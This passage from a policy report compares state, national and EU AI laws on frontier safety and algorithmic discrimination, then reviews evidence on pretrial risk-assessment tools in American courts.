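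Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it could give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest models, when smaller and more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not take into account whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. This was an argument for regulating systems by their use, as Colorado had just done, and tools used in bail decisions would be good candidates for such regulation.

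SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the computing threshold despite that reasoning and applied most of its duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Senator Scott Wiener sponsored both bills.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent harm | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | None, but large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
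| Full shutdown | The developer must be able to do it | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, a small sum for a company that can spend $1 billion on training. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have brought back outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision before the final vote.

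SB 53 does require some useful information. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model they release, and large developers must include a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. Large developers must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use only internally. Encode takes some credit for this provision. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

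The main weakness is that the developer writes the framework it has to follow, so a company that promises little can comply more easily than one that promises a great deal. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general argue that a company's precautions were unreasonable even if it had carried out its own plan. Companies saw this as unpredictable liability for what other people might do with their models. Wiener dropped that provision and got a law the governor was willing to sign.

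The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. This definition largely excludes discrimination, because a biased system can harm thousands of people but usually does so through many separate decisions.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar negotiation in a few months. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after legislative leaders agreed to bring it much closer to SB 53. The amended law drops the ban and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

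The law still goes further than California's in some ways. It requires large developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new act.

Illinois restored one of the provisions that California had given up. Its law, SB 315, requires yearly third-party audits of frontier models, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). The bill was awaiting the governor's signature when Brennen wrote in July. Governor J. B. Pritzker had signed it by September, according to a Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026).

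The outside audits in the Illinois law are a significant addition to SB 53, because an auditor can look at internal records that a company would never publish and may notice when it has not done what it promised. But if the auditor only checks the company against its own framework, a company with a vague framework may still pass. An audit also comes with no automatic power to stop a release, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden release in the worst cases.

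### Three systems under three laws

Suppose a Colorado county scores arrested people with a points-based bail tool, a Denver company with 200 employees uses software to rank job applicants, and a large developer offers a frontier-model chatbot in Colorado and California. The table shows the main duties that would apply to each.

| System | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado's 2026 act | California's SB 53 |
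|---|---|---|---|
| County bail tool | Probably none | Probably none | None |
| Hiring software | Reasonable care, risk programme, yearly impact assessment, notice, reasons, correction, appeal | Notice, explanation after a rejection, correction, human review where commercially reasonable, records | None |
| Frontier model in a general chatbot | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | None, if the developer does not market it for consequential decisions and its policy forbids them | Safety framework, published reports, risk summaries, incident reports, whistleblower protection |

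A lawyer might argue that a bail decision is an "essential government service" under either Colorado act. But legislators had removed release decisions from the 2024 bill, which is a good reason for a court to reject this reading. Both acts also apply to people "doing business" in Colorado, a phrase that doesn't fit a county court well. The bail tool falls outside the 2026 act because of where the county uses it, even though it fits the act's definition of the technology very well. That definition covers any computation that turns personal data into a score to guide a decision.

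SB 53 does not cover the bail tool or ordinary hiring software because neither is a frontier model. If the Denver company replaced its software with the frontier model, Colorado's 2026 act would still apply to the company. The model's developer would have duties under that act only if it had marketed, configured or licensed the model for decisions such as hiring. The developer would still have duties under SB 53, but it could meet all of them without finding out whether the model ranks black and white applicants differently.

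The three laws therefore leave the county's defendants in the same position as in 2020. Even the stronger Colorado act would not have changed their position, so its repeal was a bigger loss for job applicants, tenants and borrowers than for people in jail.

### Counting the laws

The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, tracked 210 bills in 42 states in 2025 that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. It sorted them into four groups by subject: particular uses, such as health care or hiring; particular technologies, such as chatbots and frontier models; liability and accountability; and government use and strategy. About 20 became law. The think tank noticed legislators moving away from broad frameworks a year before Colorado repealed its act.

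New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts enacted laws and uses a much wider definition of an AI law, so its totals are not comparable with the Forum's. Brennen, who directs the centre, gives these figures:

| | 2025, to 1 July | 2025, whole year | 2026, to 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laws | 121 | 159 | 109 |
| Data-centre laws | 27 | 37 | 28 |
| States with new AI laws | 39 | 46 | 29 |

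If the number of AI laws grows by the same proportion in the second half of 2026 as it did in the second half of 2025, the total for the year will be about 143. This estimate is rough because it depends heavily on California, which had enacted no AI laws by July. Mills reports that California has since enacted one, SB 813. Pritzker's signature brought the number of states with a full frontier law to three. Connecticut adopted one part of the same model, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers, but did not require risk assessments, incident reports or audits.

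Brennen counts 14 state laws passed in early 2026 on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. State legislators introduced more than 100 such bills. Most of the new laws require warnings that the chatbot is not human, along with measures on self-harm and on sexual content involving minors. California and New York had passed similar laws in 2025, bringing the total to at least 16, compared with three full frontier laws.

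Brennen also describes a "near total collapse of broad algorithmic discrimination protection" in 2026. The main evidence is Colorado, which had the only law that broad. Narrower protections survived or grew. Illinois bans employers from using AI in ways that result in illegal discrimination, and at least six new state laws restrict how health insurers use AI.

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. Some companies will have to let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human reviewer. But Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules apply only to software that replaces human judgement. If a recruiter understands how the software ranks candidates, weighs other information and can overrule the ranking, California's rules do not apply, but Colorado's still may. California also exempts many smaller businesses,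 while Colorado's 2026 act has no exemption based on size.

### Did frontier laws displace discrimination laws?

The clearest losses for laws on discrimination happened outside the states that took up frontier AI. If frontier laws had displaced discrimination laws, the losses should be concentrated in those states. Colorado repealed its broad discrimination law without passing a frontier one. Virginia's legislature approved a similar discrimination bill in early 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March, six months before SB 53 became law. Illinois has both a frontier law and its rule on discrimination by employers.

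California offers better evidence of displacement. In August 2024 its legislators approved SB 1047 but did not pass AB 2930, which would have required impact assessments for automated decisions. In September 2025 they approved SB 53 and postponed AB 1018, the successor to AB 2930. An advocate for people harmed by automated decisions could reasonably wonder whether the frontier bills had used up the legislature's time or its willingness to regulate AI.

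But the frontier bills also lost a great deal in those two years, including their duty of care and outside audits. The changes look more like a general retreat from laws that let officials judge a company's precautions than a simple shift in legislators' concern from discrimination to catastrophe, which should have made the frontier laws stronger. The votes alone can't show whether anyone traded one bill for the other, but minutes of the private negotiations or interviews with the members who set the agenda could.

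Business opposition explains more. Both kinds of law attracted it, but a discrimination law applies to far more companies. SB 53 places its main duties on a handful of very large developers, and one of them, Anthropic, endorsed it. Colorado's act covered landlords, insurers, lenders, hospitals and most large employers. In October 2026 business groups from technology, banking and other industries were still pressing the attorney general to revise his draft rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. A governor who wants to please both advocates and employers will find it easier to sign a law that doesn't affect most employers.

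In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome". It created a task force in the Department of Justice to challenge them in court and told the Department of Commerce to explore withholding broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. It criticised Colorado's act by name, on the grounds that a ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false answers. Colorado had already begun to retreat from its act by postponing it, but the order gave the state another reason to continue.

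The threat to withhold money had no clear effect on which states passed AI laws. By July, states that had passed one in 2026 stood to receive an average of $742.2 million in broadband funds, compared with $920.9 million for states that had not. This gap could suggest that the states with most to lose held back, but Brennen calculates that it would reverse once California passed a law, to $873.7 million for states with a law and $779.6 million for those without. There was no simple partisan divide either, since 61% of the states under full Republican control had passed an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

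The order may have had more influence on the subjects of the laws. It exempted child safety and data centres from its proposals for preemption, and these were two of the most active subjects in 2026. Eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control passed laws on companion chatbots or similar products. Brennen cautions that both subjects would probably have attracted attention without the order. The order did not exempt frontier AI laws, yet Illinois passed one. By then the administration was delaying some frontier models on national-security grounds, which made it harder to argue that nobody should supervise them.

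Child safety therefore more plausibly competes with discrimination for legislators' attention than catastrophic risk does. In 2026, for example, Colorado weakened its discrimination law and passed a chatbot safety act, HB 26-1263. The attorney general's office is writing the rules for both in a single proceeding, so the same officials have to divide their time between them. This does not prove that one subject displaced the other, because legislators had been trying to weaken the discrimination law before chatbots became a popular subject.

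None of these explanations accounts for the lack of protection for defendants. The executive order also exempted a state's own purchase and use of AI, so a legislature could regulate bail tools without challenging its plan for preemption. Few private employers would have to comply with such a law, and the industry most affected would be a small group of vendors. Colorado's senators considered wording for such a rule in 2024 and removed it.

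## How have national governments and international bodies divided bias from safety?

National governments have mostly separated bias from safety by assigning them to different bodies or setting different deadlines for them. Britain left bias out of its 2023 summit on frontier AI, and in 2025 it removed bias from the work of its AI testing institute. The United States withdrew an order that covered both subjects, then began to supervise models that can attack computer networks. The European Union kept both in one law, but the law's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect first, and in 2026 the EU postponed the duties most relevant to discrimination.

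These decisions mix three changes that are easy to confuse, though a government can make any one of them without the others. A move from bias to safety changes which harms officials study. A move from safety to national security narrows the focus to dangers a defence or intelligence agency would recognise, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and may leave out loss of control. Deregulation removes or delays binding duties, whatever harm they address.

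### The summit at Bletchley Park

The British government hosted the first global summit on AI safety in November 2023. Its guide, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined AI safety as preventing harms from AI, whether physical, psychological or economic, to anyone from one person to the whole world. This definition was broad enough to include a biased bail score, but the guide limited the summit mainly to two frontier risks, misuse (such as help with a biological or cyber attack) and loss of control. It described misinformation, discrimination and mass automation as "best addressed by the existing international processes", such as those at the Council of Europe, and by each country's own policies.

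More than 100 organisations and experts, including Amnesty International, the American trade union federation AFL-CIO and the AI Now Institute, criticised the summit in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes the letter at length. The signatories called the summit a "closed door event" that concentrated on speculation about remote risks. They gave examples of harms that people already suffered, such as losing a job because of an algorithm, unfair profiling for a loan, and "discredited predictive policing". They argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones, but didn't ask Sunak to ignore frontier AI.

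The government kept the scope narrow to avoid duplicating other work. A narrow agenda may also have made agreement easier. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed the summit's declaration along with the European Union, and they would probably have found it harder to agree on what counts as unfair treatment by police. But leaving bias to other forums helps the people it harms only if those forums address it. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group, which helped organise the letter, said that British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed citizens to "error and bias on a massive scale".

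*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, treated bias and safety unequally. The signatories called fairness, privacy and bias mitigation "critically important" and promised to address them through existing forums. They set an agenda only for frontier AI, which included shared scientific evidence, risk-based national policies and an international research network.

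### From the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute

Britain's new AI Safety Institute started with a wider remit than the summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised that it would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control. The institute planned to test models in four areas, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023):

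- abilities that could help criminals or other attackers
- effects on society, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination
- the strength of a model's safeguards
- abilities that could lead to loss of control

Under the plan, the AI Safety Institute might also develop ways to check training data for bias. It was not a regulator and could not stop a company from releasing a model. The institute later recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to direct its research on societal impacts, so this part of the plan had at least one senior staff member.

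On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet Kyle said in the same release that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle said in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had.

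These statements fit the 2023 remit only if the institute had done little of its planned work on bias. A count of its tests by subject before February 2025 would show whether the change ended existing work or only planned work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned" by the decision, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to deal with harms from bias.

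In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department dealt with bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people who develop remedies for discrimination. He did not say that either programme would test new frontier models for discrimination, as the institute had planned to do.

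In July 2026 a new reorganisation broke up Kyle's former department. According to the UK government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, while the Office for Equality and Opportunity moved from the Cabinet Office to the housing and local government ministry. The fact sheet does not list a ministry responsible for the department's work on algorithmic bias. Another ministry may have taken it over, but ministers can no longer answer Birtwistle by pointing to the department Kyle named.

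Britain therefore shifted its institute's focus from bias to safety, but did not narrow safety to national security to the same extent. In his letter, Kyle warned that dangers might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. The AI Security Institute still lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas.

The institute also took on some harms that already have victims. A new criminal misuse team would study fraud and AI-generated sexual images of children. But the institute dropped bias, which employers, lenders and public authorities often cause without breaking any criminal law. A security agency is badly placed to pursue Burke's complaint, because the organisation using the biased software may be another part of the government.

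The institute had never imposed duties on anyone, so removing bias from its work was not deregulation. But earlier that week, Britain had declined to sign a pact on open, inclusive and ethical AI at the Paris AI Action Summit because the pact lacked "practical clarity", which made some observers suspect a wider retreat. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* interpreted both decisions as signs that the government wanted growth without much regulation, which may have been the motive, although neither decision repealed a rule.

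### American policy from 2022 to 2025

The White House's nonbinding 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had separate principles on safe systems and on protection from algorithmic discrimination. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also addressed bias and added frontier AI. It required developers of models that might evade human control or pose other dangers to give the government the results of safety tests.

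President Trump rescinded the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025, according to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026). He called the requirement to share test results one of his predecessor's most "radical practices". Rescinding the order ended federal commitments on both bias and safety, so it was deregulation rather than a move from one to the other.

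The change at the federal testing institute shows the move to national security more clearly. In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", look for hidden vulnerabilities in rival countries' systems, and resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. The statement mentioned neither discrimination nor loss of control, though the words "such as" allow for other risks.

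Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had operated "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But he also said that AI systems would have to remain secure under national-security standards. Carvao (2025) found this language somewhat contradictory and described a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

The institute had already worked on national security under its old name, setting up a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and others to test models for dangerous capabilities. CAISI kept and expanded this group, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, a notice from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. Lutnick made this part of the old programme the centre's main purpose.

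The Trump administration still worries about one kind of bias, a model's political slant. Civil-rights groups are more concerned with unequal treatment of applicants or defendants. Because these concerns differ, an official can promise to remove bias from AI while weakening protection against discrimination. Trump issued an order against "woke AI", and his December 2025 order on state laws objected to Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

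### Government access before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full. It set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop a secret benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
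2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose together which partners get early access, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

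Participation is voluntary, and by its own terms the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a new means of attack. Its idea of danger is much narrower than Biden's. A model that can break into well-defended networks could become a covered model even if it ranks job applicants fairly. A model that routinely rejects qualified black applicants or resists human control would fall outside the order unless it also had strong cyber abilities.

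Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval of a general release. The company evidently did not want the limited launch, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no company could now regard the framework as voluntary. The liberal think tank has opposed Trump on many subjects, but the order of events supports its argument.

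The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' September report, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent judgements. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download, including advanced Chinese ones.

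This is not simply a return to regulation. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* sees the June order as more of the administration's usual reliance on executive discretion, not as a step towards responsible regulation of risk. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* similarly describes the administration intervening in individual companies without clear rules. Under such a system, a developer can face a severe restriction without any published duty that a citizen could read or a court could easily apply.

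*What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the White House asks Congress for new federal action in five of the seven parts of its plan for AI legislation, on child safety, fraud, intellectual property, worker training and energy. The main thing the plan would leave unregulated is frontier AI development, and discrimination is not among the five subjects. The administration asked Congress for neither civil rights protections nor strong laws on catastrophic risk, so it was not trading one for the other. It used existing powers when a particular model alarmed it.

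Frontier safety advocates are trying to widen the government's interest beyond hacking. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers tell the federal government how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The proposal had an obvious audience in a task force under Jay Clayton, which was already working out the government's relationship with AI developers.

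### The European timetable

The EU's AI Act covers both concerns. It regulates high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, lending, policing and courts, and places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. The high-risk rules are closest to the COMPAS dispute. For example, they require providers to examine their data for possible bias and to make human oversight possible.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table gives the new dates from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable that the Parliament's researchers updated in October 2026.

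| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models, at first without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and the start of enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans added by the Omnibus |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and policing (originally August 2026) |
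| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

Under the original timetable, the duties on general-purpose models would have started a year before those on hiring software. The gap is now 28 months. If a biased hiring tool rejects someone in Lyon in January 2027, that person can still use ordinary discrimination law, but the employer and the tool's provider will not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. The developer of any general-purpose model the tool uses will have had duties for 17 months.

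The official explanation is partly that technical standards are late. Companies that follow certain European standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but the bodies writing those standards for high-risk systems missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one by October 2026. Missing standards can't be the whole explanation, because general-purpose models have none either, and the European Commission has not requested any. Developers of those models have a Code of Practice instead, and the EU could have tried something similar for hiring tools.

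The difference more likely arises, as in Colorado, because rules on high-risk systems affect far more businesses. The Omnibus also responded to a broader campaign to reduce burdens on European companies. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and that the changes were mostly cosmetic, since the EU had only given itself more time. If so, advocates for people facing discrimination must wait 16 months longer for the duties on hiring tools but have not lost them, whereas Colorado's legislators repealed that state's duties.

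The Omnibus also extended restrictions to some immediate harms, including intimate deepfakes made without consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the AI research project ALFIE. As in Britain, politicians found these harms easier to act on than discrimination.

### Discrimination in the Code of Practice

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those that pose a "systemic risk". This is a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could significantly affect the EU, for example by harming public health, safety or fundamental rights. The Code of Practice advises developers on how to comply. When a draft of the code moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one, legislators who had negotiated the Act objected that the drafters were reinterpreting it.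 The Act's reference to fundamental rights supports their objection, since freedom from discrimination is one of those rights.

The drafters could also point to the same definition's requirement that a risk be specific to advanced capabilities, since a simple scoring program can discriminate as badly as a frontier model. On this view, discrimination belongs under the high-risk rules, which apply to a hiring tool however simple its software is. The counterargument is that frontier models can add a new problem. If thousands of employers build their hiring tools on one model, they may all repeat the same bias and wrongly reject the same applicants.

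The final code, from July 2025, kept the draft's four compulsory subjects, which include cyberattacks and loss of control but not discrimination. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so they can't ignore discrimination entirely. But they must always assess the four compulsory subjects, and have more freedom to conclude that discrimination by their models is not a systemic risk.

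Leaving discrimination mainly to the Act's high-risk rules was reasonable when they were due to apply in August 2026. The Omnibus made it much less reasonable by delaying those rules, which were meant to address biased hiring software, to December 2027. The code will not make up for the delay.

### Comparing the mandates

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support an international scientific report on advanced AI, and Britain's institute provided the report's secretariat. The International AI Safety Report 2026 sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the last category includes harms to society such as mass job losses. This range is wider than the two risks at Bletchley and far wider than the cyber benchmark in Trump's order, but the 2026 edition left out bias even though it covered other social harms.

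| Mandate | Covers discrimination? | Covers loss of control? | Binds developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley agenda, 2023 | Left to other forums | Yes | No |
| UK institute, 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| UK institute, since 2025 | No | Yes | No |
| Biden's order, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| CAISI, 2025 statement | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No |
| Trump's order, June 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not formally |
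| EU AI Act | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | Yes, since August 2025 | Yes |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | No | Yes | No |

Each of the three changes appears in a different column. Britain's institute changed only its answer on discrimination. CAISI's statement also left out loss of control, so Americans worried about runaway AI had reason to be disappointed, as did those worried about bias. The last column shows deregulation, which affected both subjects in the United States in January 2025. The EU's delay is also deregulation, at least temporarily, but it mainly affected the rules against discrimination.

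Germany has not yet settled these questions. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to found an AI security institute. According to LawAI, a legal research organisation, the decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity. The first staff are to work on security under the federal cybersecurity office and on safety under the agency that regulates telecommunications and energy networks. A junior minister has since suggested that the institute will grow into something broader. LawAI contrasts this broader role with the 2024 Seoul summit statement, in which governments described such institutes more narrowly as bodies for safety research, testing and guidance.

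## What has become of algorithms in criminal justice?

Algorithms have spread further through American criminal justice since Revanur founded Encode in 2020. Every California court now uses a pretrial risk assessment tool, police still jail innocent people after mistaken facial recognition matches, and some officers use generative AI to draft their reports. Bail scores have mattered less than either side expected because judges often ignore them. The advocates who left for frontier AI probably had little effect on any of this, and state budgets, court rulings and police demand explain more of it.

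### Pretrial tools after Proposition 25

California kept paying for risk tools after voters rejected Proposition 25. The legislature had already set aside $75 million for pilot projects in 2019, and in 2021 it extended the programme to all 58 county courts. The Public Policy Institute of California had earlier counted 49 counties with a tool. All 58 now have one, and the state spends $70 million a year on the programme, according to the Judicial Council of California's *Report to the Legislature* (2026).

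Courts received 172,456 risk reports in the year to June 2024, according to the council's previous annual report, *Pretrial Release* (2025). Thirty-six counties use or are moving to the Public Safety Assessment, partly because staff can complete it without an interview. Eleven use a tool from Virginia, one uses a Californian tool, and ten use the Ohio Risk Assessment System. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee points out that the Ohio system's developers trained it on only 452 defendants, all from Ohio. A California county would have to test the system on its own defendants to know whether it works there.

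The California Legislature's *SB36* (2019) requires pretrial agencies to test their risk assessment tools for accuracy and for bias by gender, race or ethnicity at least once every three years, and to publish the results. The Judicial Council also reports each year on possible bias in state-funded programmes, according to its web page *Pretrial Release*. Outsiders can therefore routinely see some of the information that ProPublica had to request from Broward County. But the law does not settle the COMPAS dispute, because it requires only "scientifically accepted methods", which could mean testing for equal error rates or for equally reliable scores.

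No comparable recent count covers the whole country. The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration* describes an older database of more than 1,000 counties in 46 states and reports, from interviews with officials, that few places checked whether their tools achieved anything. In an older survey by the Pretrial Justice Institute, nearly three-quarters of counties used the tools to choose between release and detention, a use that APPR's guidance rules out.

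### Do judges follow the scores?

Two randomised trials of the Public Safety Assessment provide the best evidence. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court officials saw the score in a random half of first hearings between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data from this trial. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paperwork, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. In both trials, the score came with a recommendation on whether to require cash bail.

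| | Dane County, Wisconsin | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Tool recommended release without cash bail | 64% | 65% |
| Released without cash bail, score not shown | 74.8% | 18.3% |
| Released without cash bail, score shown | 74.4% | 23.6% |
| Decision matched the tool, score not shown | 70% | 42% |
| Decision matched the tool, score shown | 76% | 48% |

The tool recommended leniency at almost the same rate in both places, yet officials in Wisconsin released about three-quarters of people without cash bail, while judges in Utah released about a fifth. The defendants may have differed, but the local court evidently mattered far more than the score. The tool was harsher than the officials in Wisconsin and much more lenient than the judges in Utah, so the effect of abolishing it would depend on the place.

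In Utah, showing judges the score led to about one more release without cash bail for every 19 defendants. Judges who saw the score still required bail or detention for most of the people the tool recommended releasing. Combining the rearrest rates that Imai and colleagues report for each type of case gives an overall rate of about 16% without the score and 17% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

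In Dane County, decisions hardly changed overall because the score made officials stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports in its final results that, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, the share released without cash bail fell from 58% to 45% when officials saw the score. But 28% of all defendants whose scores officials saw were arrested again, compared with 27% of the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

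Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. The score may have been poor at separating risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County. Bail itself may also have had little effect, since they estimate it changed the behaviour of only about 5% of arrested people. If so, even a perfect score could not have improved the results much.

### Are the tools better than judges?

Researchers often measure a tool's accuracy as the chance that it gives a higher score to a person who reoffends than to one who does not. A coin toss would have an accuracy of 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools that found values from 0.64 to 0.73. The tools are useful predictors but make many mistakes.

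The strongest result in favour of algorithms comes from a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and others, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. It used past cases to compare judges with a machine-learning model. Judges released people with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48% risk. By ranking defendants more consistently, the model could have reduced crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. It could also have reduced racial disparities.

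By contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that automatically following the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations in Dane County would have led to more mistakes than leaving decisions to officials, especially by requiring bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. Replacing the officials with a large language model would also have made decisions worse. These findings are compatible with Kleinberg's because his model was more sophisticated than the points-based tools most courts use, and nobody has shown that judges would follow it.

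The evidence on race is also mixed. Across 11 studies in one review, pretrial tools were generally about as accurate for different racial groups, though three found them less accurate for defendants of colour. But judges can also add bias. In Virginia, judges who departed from a sentencing tool's advice tended to give black defendants longer sentences. This supports the claim probation officials made to California voters that a tool could reduce bias, although the trial in Dane County found no such benefit.

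Imai and colleagues identify a more basic problem. A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would change it. Suppose two defendants each have a 30% chance of a new arrest. Bail might prevent the arrest in one case and only keep the other defendant in jail because they can't afford to pay. Whether the score improved Utah's decisions therefore depends partly on how much harm one thinks bail does, because the more lenient decisions look better if bail does more harm.

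Some evaluations of whole reform programmes are more favourable. A study of over 90,000 cases in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, found less use of money bail after the county adopted the Public Safety Assessment, according to Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release*. Arnold Ventures paid for the tool's development. California's pilot projects released more people and saw fewer rearrests, according to California Courts Newsroom's *Pretrial Programs Released More Defendants Before Trial, Decreased Rearrest Rates*. But Mecklenburg changed other policies at the same time, and nearly all the California projects also sent court date reminders, so neither result can be credited to the scores alone.

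Giving defendants a lawyer may work better. In a year-long field experiment in Pittsburgh, having a public defender at the first bail hearing made cash bail or detention less likely without increasing missed court dates, according to the University at Albany's *Legal Representation at Initial Bail Hearings*. A lawyer can tell the judge about a defendant's job or sick child, neither of which is an input to the Public Safety Assessment.

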